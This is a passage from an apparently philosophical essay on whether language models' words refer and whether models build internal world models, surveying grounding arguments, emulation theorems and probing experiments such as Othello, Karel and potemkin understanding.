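In a simplified example, a model has only three candidates for the word after "Paris is the capital of". It gives "France" a probability of 0.6, "Texas" 0.3 and "fashion" 0.1. If the actual next word is "France", the gradients of the loss with respect to the three scores are −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its gradient, so it raises the score of "France" and lowers the other two, "Texas" the most. As training repeats this over many texts, the distinctions that people draw between Paris, France and Paris, Texas become part of the model's parameters.

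As further evidence, Rhee cites experiments in which researchers strengthened an internal pattern associated with the Golden Gate Bridge and the model's answers shifted toward the bridge.

Profiles explain well how context selects a referent. They could also explain the difference between Peano the mathematician and Peano the baker, because the model relies on a different profile for each. But they don't explain why a profile is about one particular thing. A profile inside a model is a pattern of relations, and the permutation argument showed that such a pattern stays the same if two lamps trade places throughout, so the causal chain has to rule out the swap. Rhee more or less grants this, since he says that grounding comes from human practice and that mathematics can't create reference from nothing.

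### Images, robots and tools

In their preprint *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that sensors and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. In a later blog post about the paper, they observe that models now more often process images and work with tools. By the preprint's argument, these abilities don't by themselves settle whether a model's words refer, even though a model that can process images of Paris may seem better placed to refer to the city than one that has only processed text about it.

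On their account, a model trained only on text can meet both conditions, so sensors aren't necessary. They aren't sufficient either, because a sensor doesn't by itself give any state the right function. A typical way to train a model on pictures is to have it predict whether an image and a caption belong together in the training data. The model learns to place images near their captions in a single space of vectors. That may be another pattern of co-occurrence, between pixels and words, and the model's states might have no function beyond matching the two.

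Floridi and colleagues also think images aren't enough, but for a different reason. A photo of a coffee cup is a representation that people made with a device, so in their diagram it counts as more content rather than as contact with the world. They say the same about search results and other tool outputs, and even about a robot's sensors, which deliver digital data instead of experience. They cite evidence that image-processing models respond differently from people to an object's orientation and to what one could do with it.

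This seems too strict. A person's retina also turns light into signals, and the brain processes them. Floridi and colleagues themselves say that a system with its own limited causal connections to the world would partially solve the grounding problem, and they give robots and image-processing models as examples of where such connections might come from. They then rule these out because the systems process representations and don't have experiences. So their objection to robots is that robots aren't conscious, and someone who thinks that reference needs only causes and functions has no reason to accept it.

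Tools may make more of a difference than pictures. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that deletes a file and then finds that it can't open it. This gives the word "file" about as direct a connection to files as a word can have. The model can use a file's name to access the file, and what it does next depends on what it finds there, which is what Newell and Simon meant by designation. Whether a program the model has written runs or crashes also doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it. If engineers use such results in further training, they reward the model for being right about the program, so the gap between truth and the raters' opinions mostly disappears.

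This helps only with things the tools can reach. No tool gives a model access to Peano, so it still relies on what people wrote about him. The feedback also arrives mostly as text and changes the model's parameters only if somebody trains the model on it. According to the same book, nobody seems to have tested whether acting through tools changes how models represent the meanings of words.

### What a model means by its words

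Paul Grice held that what a speaker means depends on what she intends her listeners to recognize. If he was right, a model means something by "Peano" only if it has intentions toward its readers, which no theory of inherited names requires. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, thinks that theories in Grice's tradition rely on assumptions about people that fit predictive systems badly, and he prefers probabilistic approaches. These may be better for studying conversations with machines, but they partly change the question from what the model means to how well the exchange works.

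Reto Gubelmann defends models more directly. According to Gvoždiak, he holds that the meaning of an utterance is grounded in a community's norms for using language, and that the grounding problem therefore doesn't arise for language models. A model can learn these norms from the traces they leave in its training data. Floridi and colleagues answer that following a pattern of use isn't the same as taking part in a practice, which for them, as for Brandom, involves giving reasons and bearing responsibility for what one says. When a model gets negative feedback in training, an algorithm changes its parameters without the model considering whether the criticism was fair.

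They are right about the training algorithm, but during a conversation a model can give reasons and respond to an objection. It is hard to say whether the model is really doing this or only something that resembles it, for much the same reasons that it was hard to say whether Claude answers for its proofs. Responsibility is the clearest difference at present, since people hold developers and users to account for what a model writes.

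*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain by showing that a model's states refer if this isn't evidence that the model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that it understands anything. One answer is that reference allows the output to be true or false about something in particular. Floridi and colleagues discuss an Air Canada chatbot that told a customer about a refund policy the airline didn't have. The customer could show that the statement was false because it was about Air Canada's refunds, whatever was happening inside the chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and made the airline pay.

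## Whether language models build an internal model of what words describe

Even if a chatbot's words refer to things, the chatbot may contain nothing that keeps track of those things. In the Chinese room, the cards kept track of the two lamps. Nobody writes such cards for a language model, so researchers have tried to find out whether something like them develops during training, and how to recognize it among the model's millions or billions of numbers.

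### What assertions can teach

Besides the octopus, Bender and Koller imagined a learner that reads all the Java code on GitHub, a code-sharing website, but never sees a program run. They argued that it couldn't learn what the programs do, but admitted that the tests programmers write complicate this argument. In Python, for example, a test might read `x = 3; assert x == 3`. Programmers expect their tests to pass, so a learner could take this one as evidence that `x` equals 3 at that point.

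Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much a learner could get from such assertions under ideal conditions. Their learner can ask an oracle any finite number of questions about two expressions e and e′ in a context κ, where "context" just means the text on either side. The oracle answers

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same denotation in κ, and 0 otherwise.

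The learner must then turn each expression into a representation. It succeeds if a second program, without access to the oracle, can use any two representations to determine whether their expressions have the same denotation in a given context. Merrill and colleagues call this *emulation*.

Whether emulation is possible depends on a property of the language called *strong transparency*, which means that every expression has the same denotation wherever it can occur. Simple arithmetic is strongly transparent, since `2+6` denotes 8 by itself and inside `2+6+4`. Python isn't, because `x` denotes 2 in `x = 2; x + 6` and something else after a different assignment.

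The first theorem is that a learner can emulate any strongly transparent language, and the proof is a simple procedure. To represent `2+6`, the learner goes through all possible strings, shortest first, asking the oracle whether each one has the same denotation, and stops at the first match, `8`. The position of `8` in the list becomes the representation of `2+6`. The expression `4+4` gets the same position, while `2+7` gets the position of `9`. The search always ends because the list includes the expression itself. Since denotations don't vary with context, two expressions have the same denotation in every context exactly when their positions are equal.

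This result shows something about what text can teach, but it concerns only which expressions have the same value. If we read each numeral n as 2 to the power n, and `+` as "times", then `2+6` and `8` both denote 256, and the oracle gives the same answers as it does under the ordinary reading. Even perfect emulation would therefore not rule out the powers-of-two reading.

The second theorem concerns programs like this one.

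```
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Each program has a particular number in place of `n`. `M` has the same hidden value throughout the language, which may be infinite. Other programs are identical except that they end in `print(True)`. The learner has to work out when `leq()` and `True` have the same value.

Suppose the learner asks about programs in which `n` is at most 1,000, and the oracle always says that the two agree. Those answers fit both an infinite `M` and `M` = 1,001, but when `n` is 1,001, `leq()` is true in the first language and false in the second. The learner has the same evidence in both cases and builds the same representations, so it must be wrong about one of the languages. Asking more questions doesn't help, because a larger finite `M` would fit those answers too.

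This is almost the quus problem written in Python, with `M` as the threshold, and a person with the same evidence would do no better. Merrill and colleagues also point out that the task becomes easy if `n` has a known upper limit. A learner could find an `M` below a million in about 20 questions by halving the range of candidates each time. Their definition of emulation allows no mistakes in any of infinitely many contexts, a much stricter standard than anyone applies to human speakers. They expect English to be harder than code, because the referent of a word like "that" can depend on things outside the text, but they don't claim to have proved anything about English.

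### Training a model on truth values

A theorem about an ideal learner doesn't establish what ordinary training achieves. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, using a small logical language that has only `T` (true), `F` (false), "and", "or", "not" and parentheses. They generated 819 million strings such as `(T∧F)=(F∨F)`, in which both sides always have the same truth value. Neither side was ever just `T` or `F`, so no string directly stated that something was true.

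They trained one model to predict the next symbol, as GPT-2 does, and another to fill in missing symbols, as RoBERTa does. In one test of each model, a *probe*, which is a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input, classified whether two new sentences had the same truth value. The other test checked whether the model itself gave a higher probability to the correct truth value for a new sentence.

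Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments with a non-transparent variant of the language, in which `(¬T)` also changes the meaning of `T` in certain other parts of the sentence. Evaluating a `T` therefore requires looking at the text around it. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy on every test.

| Model and test | Transparent language | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Next-symbol model, probe | 98.8% | 79.9% |
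| Next-symbol model, direct test | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Fill-in model, probe | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| Fill-in model, direct test | 95.4% | 50.4% |

Models trained only on strings can learn to evaluate formulas they have never seen, though they do it less well when meanings shift with context. The choice of training strings mattered a lot. When Wu and colleagues left out strings of the form `a=a`, the next-symbol model's score on the probe test fell to chance. Without the reversed strings `b=a`, it fell to 92.7 percent. The model therefore needed text that showed how "equals" behaves, which ordinary text may do less neatly.

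As with the first theorem, success here doesn't determine what the symbols denote. If `T` meant "false", `F` meant "true", and the meanings of "and" and "or" were swapped, every string in the training data would still be correct, for the same reason that one logic gate can compute both AND and OR.

Wu and colleagues also looked for a kind of context dependence that occurs in English. Lois Lane can believe that Superman is a hero without believing that Clark Kent is, although they are the same man. Similarly, "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" can differ in truth value, whereas "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" can't. The researchers joined sentences of both kinds with "and" so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the word "wants". The probes scored 50.4 percent on these longer sentences for the largest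 GPT-2 and 51.0 percent for a large version of BERT.

Those models date from 2019 and 2018, so the result is mainly of historical interest. A failed probe is also weak evidence that a model lacks the information. In the logic experiment, the probe failed on the fill-in model even though that model gave the right truth value 95 percent of the time.

### What a probe can show

Even a successful probe may compute information itself rather than find it in the model. The experimenter chooses the categories, labels the examples and trains the probe to find them, which makes the probe a kind of outside interpreter. A good probe is much better than the mapping from the rock to the traffic light, because it also works on cases that weren't in its training data. But a powerful enough probe could calculate the position in a board game from a bare list of moves, even if the model had never done so, because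 the moves determine the position.

Researchers have two main ways to test what a probe's success shows about a model. They can run the same probe on something that shouldn't contain the information, such as a network with random parameters, and see how much worse it does. Or they can *intervene*, by changing the model's internal numbers so that the probe outputs a different state, then checking whether the model's own output changes to match. If the model doesn't use the information the probe found, there is no reason for its output to change in the right way.

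### The Othello board

The best-known experiment of this kind appears in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A player flips an opponent's disc to her own color by trapping it between two of hers, and every move must trap at least one disc. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game as a sequence of moves, each represented by a symbol for one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The input didn't specify that the squares formed a grid, that there were two colors or that discs could flip.

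After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To check whether it had memorized games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. On test games, that copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02 percent of the time.

They then trained probes to tell from the model's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums, got at least 20 percent of squares wrong. More flexible probes got only 1.7 percent wrong at the best layer. The flexible probes got about 26 percent wrong on a network with random parameters, so most of their success came from what the model had learned.

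Li and colleagues intervened by adjusting the model's internal numbers partway through its calculation until the probe's reading of one square changed, for example from white to black. This changes which moves are legal. In 1,000 test positions, the model's original predictions differed from the new set of legal moves by an average of 2.68 moves. After the intervention, they differed by 0.12. In another 1,000 positions, which no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model couldn't have seen these positions in training, so it must have been working out the legal moves from something that represented the board.

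Neel Nanda and colleagues studied the same model in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) and found that simple linear probes do work when they classify discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Li and colleagues had found a real pattern but described it in categories that didn't match how the model represents the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) examines the same question in several other language models, using new probing methods.

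Othello is a formal game, though, which limits what we can learn about words from the experiment. Somebody could invent a game with the same form as Othello but no board or discs, as Haugeland did for peg solitaire, and training on its transcripts would produce the same model. This hardly matters for Othello, because a position is nothing more than its role in the game, but it matters for words, because the things they describe, such as lamps, are more than their role in sentences.

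### Does the meaning lie in the model or in the probe?

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) tested more directly how much a probe contributes. They used Karel, a teaching language in which short programs steer a robot around a grid with obstacles. Their version had five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker and put one down. The training data was 500,000 random programs, each preceded by five examples showing the grid before and after the whole program ran. The data never included the grids in between.

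The trained model wrote a correct program for 92.4 percent of new sets of examples. For the first half of training, it mostly produced repetitive programs, and about 10 percent of all its programs were correct. Over the next quarter, its programs became much more varied, but only 25 percent were correct by the end of that quarter. Nearly all the remaining improvement came in the last quarter.

While the model was writing a program, Jin and Rinard used probes to predict where the robot would be after the commands so far, which way it would face and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The probes did fairly well, but the model might have stored only the starting grids and the list of commands, and the probes might have learned to run the program themselves.

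To test this, they changed what the commands meant and trained new probes on the same internal numbers. One version swapped left and right turns. Another reassigned all five commands so that, for example, "turn right" meant "move forward" and "move forward" meant "turn left". If the model had stored only a list of commands, a probe should learn the false meanings as easily as the true ones.

| Type of probe | True meanings | Left and right exchanged | All five reassigned |
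|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| 1-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| 2-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The scores, which combine the accuracies for position, direction and obstacles, were always highest for the true meanings, and statistical tests supported the difference. So the model did represent something about what its programs do. But the table also shows that a probe's score can be misleading by itself. The most powerful probe scored 82 for the true meanings and 76.1 for meanings that the model had no reason to represent, so only about six points are evidence about the model.

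This test resembles the lamp swap, except that exchanging left and right turns conflicts with the grids in the training data, because the robot would end up in the wrong place. If we also mirrored every grid, the exchanged meanings would fit as well as the true ones. So Jin and Rinard's method can detect a change to some of the meanings but not a rearrangement of the whole model.

### Connecting words with scenes

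Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, used transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on what was happening at the time. Unlike Othello and Karel, these transcripts involve people talking about what they see. The researchers gave each word two unrelated symbols, one for the notes and one for speech. To an untrained model, "book" in the notes and "book" in speech therefore had no more in common than any other two symbols.

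The researchers tested whether a note that mentioned a book made the model more likely to predict the spoken word "book". For each of 100 common nouns, they compared the spoken word's *surprisal* after a matching note and after notes that mentioned something else. Surprisal is −log P, where P is the probability the model gives the word, and the gain is how much lower it is after the matching note. If the probability of "book" is 0.20 after a note about a book and 0.05 after a note about a toy, the gain is log(0.20/0.05), or about 1.4 in natural logarithms. The gain grew steadily during training in transformers (the type of network behind current language models) and in a newer type called Mamba-2. It barely grew in an older type, the LSTM, which must compress everything it has read into a running summary.

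A model could also get this result by memorizing which symbols often appear near each other. How often a word's two symbols appeared together predicted the gain early in training, but less and less well as the gain kept growing.

The researchers then looked for the mechanism. Transformers contain many *attention heads*, components that copy information from one position in a text to another. A few heads in the middle layers carried information from the "book" in the note to the point just before the spoken word, and these heads helped to produce the right word. Switching them off in a 12-layer model raised average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 4.76.

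This may not be grounding in Harnad's sense, because the notes are also text and the heads therefore connect symbols with other symbols. Wu, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work can be viewed as a study of "symbol binding". Their second experiment has a better claim to show grounding, because it replaced the notes with photos, converted into numbers by a separate network trained only on images. The same kind of heads appeared, and switching them off raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11. This model resembles the Chinese room with a camera, but it learned from pictures, so it doesn't show what text alone can do.

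Researchers can also look for what text leaves out by comparing models with people, one feature at a time. The reasoning, as *Symbols and grounding in large language models* describes it, is that if grounded and ungrounded representations don't measurably differ, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for explaining human behavior. Xu and colleagues (2025) compared language models' ratings of several thousand words with people's ratings. The models came closest to people on features that don't depend directly on the senses, such as how pleasant a thing is. They did worse on sensory features and worst on movement features, such as how much people use their hands with a thing. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on visual features. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) see the study as a sign that language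 models can help psychologists distinguish what people learn through language from what they learn through their bodies.

### Good predictions from a bad map

A model can use an internal representation and still have an incoherent picture of the world. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The model nearly always produced valid routes, but the street map its routes implied contained streets that don't exist, and it performed badly when the researchers forced it to take detours.

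*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), also by Vafa and colleagues, introduces a test of how a trained model learns new tasks. The researchers give the model a few examples of a new task, see how it generalizes to other cases, and repeat this many times. For example, an Othello model might have to predict which player has more discs, which depends only on the board. If the model generalizes based on the board, it should give the same answer for all sequences of moves that lead to the same board, even after very few examples.

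Vafa and colleagues applied the test to a model that accurately predicted the orbits of planets, and the model failed. After some further training on the forces between the planets and their suns, its predictions didn't follow Newton's law of gravity.

This is compatible with the Othello interventions. Li and colleagues showed that their model used a representation of the board to predict legal moves. A model can predict legal moves without distinguishing between two boards that allow the same moves, or organizing its information in a way that helps with other tasks. Training produces whatever is good enough for prediction, which may be a complete model of the subject or a collection of shortcuts.

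### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for similar gaps in the concepts of full-sized models. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that classifies each relevant string as a correct or incorrect use of the concept, and write f\* for the correct interpretation. A few exam questions are enough to test a person's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks the second line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a *keystone* if every person who answers all of them correctly interprets the concept as f\*. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation f differs from f\*.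 The name comes from the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress an empress.

They used definitions as their keystones and tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time, but they often failed to apply the concepts they had defined correctly. About 40 percent of the examples they produced were wrong, as were about 40 percent of their attempts to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. They were wrong about whether a given example fitted the concept about 27 percent of the time. The reported failure rate for that task is 0.55, on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing.

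In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then said the word didn't rhyme. To measure how common such contradictions were, the researchers had models produce examples and later judge them. GPT-4o's judgments conflicted with its examples in about a third of cases, and o3-mini's in fewer than 2 percent.

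The claim that no person would make such mistakes has less support than the measurements do. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to a group of people, and plenty of students can recite the definition of a sonnet but not write one. The researchers did try a stricter keystone that also required several correct answers about examples, and found only a modest improvement. The models they tested are from 2024 and early 2025, and the large differences between them suggest that the problem isn't a fixed feature of language models.

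Still, the study is useful for thinking about what a model has learned from text. A definition is a string that appears in many books, so a model can learn to produce it without using it to decide what counts as an example. In Xing's terms, the model would have the right explanation of a phrase without the right denotation.

### Who did what to whom

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, and a reader has to use their order to tell who bit whom. In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (October 2026), James Fodor (not the philosopher Jerry Fodor), Murawski and Suzuki asked whether language models represent this difference as people's brains do. They wrote 108 sentences in six groups. Each group started from a sentence like "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some of the others added or replaced a word,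 and some exchanged the roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment."

Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, reports that the researchers recruited 39 people to read the sentences in a brain scanner but excluded nine for moving too much or answering too many comprehension questions wrong, which left 30. For every pair of sentences, the researchers measured the similarity in brain activity and the similarity between the vectors that various computer models assigned to the two sentences. They then calculated how strongly the two sets of similarities correlated.

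Over all 5,778 pairs, every type of model matched the brain to some extent, because most pairs differ in their words. The harder test used the 918 pairs from within a group, which share most of their words. For these pairs, the correlations in brain areas that process language were as follows.

| How the model represents a sentence | Correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 |
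| Vectors from transformers (average of five models) | −0.045 |
| Graph of the relations between words | 0.047 |
| Separate vector for each role, such as who acts and who receives | 0.070 |

A negative correlation means that sentences the model treated as especially similar tended to produce less similar brain activity. The transformers did better than a model that ignores word order, but they still gave too little weight to swaps in who did what to whom.

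Language models may still be able to tell who did what, and Fodor and colleagues say explicitly that their results don't show otherwise. They also collected similarity ratings from 502 people online. When they asked GPT-4 to rate the sentences, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838 for the difficult pairs, higher than any other method. The model with a separate vector for each role also relied on GPT-4 to work out the roles. So a language model could supply information about who did what, even though the vectors from transformers didn't arrange sentences as the brain does.

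Brain activity is also a questionable standard here. All the correlations were small, and people's ratings had almost no correlation with the brain activity for the same pairs. If brain activity doesn't match people's judgments of meaning, a model can differ from it without misunderstanding the sentences. The journal *eLife* assessed an earlier version of the study, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki's *When word order matters* (2025), and called the evidence "solid" but noted that the sentences were highly controlled.

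### Comparison with a cognitive model

A cognitive model, in Xing's sense, organizes an agent's recorded observations into objects, classes, relations and operations. The experiments provide evidence that language models have some of these parts, but rarely that a single language model has several.

| Part of a cognitive model | Evidence in language models | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| States over time | The Othello board and the position of the Karel robot | Both worlds are small and formal |
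| Objects | One pattern in Claude for the Golden Gate Bridge, across languages and pictures | A pattern needn't connect the bridge's states at different times |
| Relations | GPT-4's judgments of sentences with exchanged roles | Sentence vectors reflect the roles poorly |
| Classes | Mostly correct definitions | Models from 2024 and 2025 often applied them wrongly |
| Operations | Correct truth values for new logical formulas | The researchers chose unusually helpful training data |
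| Selection by context | 91 percent accuracy when the meaning of `T` varied | Probes found no trace of the Lois Lane distinction in GPT-2 or BERT |
| Observations of the subject matter | None in text-only training | The model has only other people's reports |
| Measurement functions | None from light to "red" in text-only training | The nearest thing turns characters into symbols |

The evidence that language models represent states over time is the strongest, because the Othello researchers changed the representation and got the output they predicted. This evidence also matters most for distinguishing a model of the world from a list of stored answers. Changing one square affected all the moves that depended on it, much as changing one card did in the Chinese room.

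The last two rows need more care, because a text-only model does make observations in a sense. Xing's definition requires a world, an observer in some state, a resolution point and a result. In a training run, these could be the real world, the training program at step 5,000, the twelfth position in a document, and the word "red". This is a valid primitive observation, with the software that divides text into symbols as its measurement function. But it is an observation of a document, so a cognitive model built only from such recordings would have texts as its objects.

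To learn about lamps from text, the model has to treat sentences as reports of what others observed. Xing accepts that people can do this, but only if they can already interpret the words. A text-only model has to learn the interpretation and the facts from the same sentences. Merrill and colleagues' first theorem shows that this can work for the relations between expressions, at least in a transparent language, but it doesn't supply the link from "red" to red light. *Language Writ Large* suggests that models perform as well as they do without such links because human language, in very large amounts, has its own constraints that keep their output coherent.

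The writer of a report has also already decided which observations belong to the same object. Someone with the camera's four recordings could learn that the lamps had changed places between moments 1 and 2, and regroup the recordings. A model that has read only "The left lamp turned green" can reason about the possibility that the lamps changed places, but it has no recordings to regroup.

Training a model on images or giving it tools changes this part of the comparison. In Wu, Ma and colleagues' experiment with photos, the network that turned image patches into numbers acted as a measurement function for light, although people had taken the photos and chosen what to photograph. *Agentic Large Language Models* defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt what they do. The code around the model, called a *harness*, runs the tools and passes back the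 results. If a model requests a file's size and gets back "40 kilobytes", there is an observer, a time, a thing observed and a result, and nobody had to notice the size first and write it down. The operating system measures the size, and the model reads the result as text, much as a person reads a thermometer.
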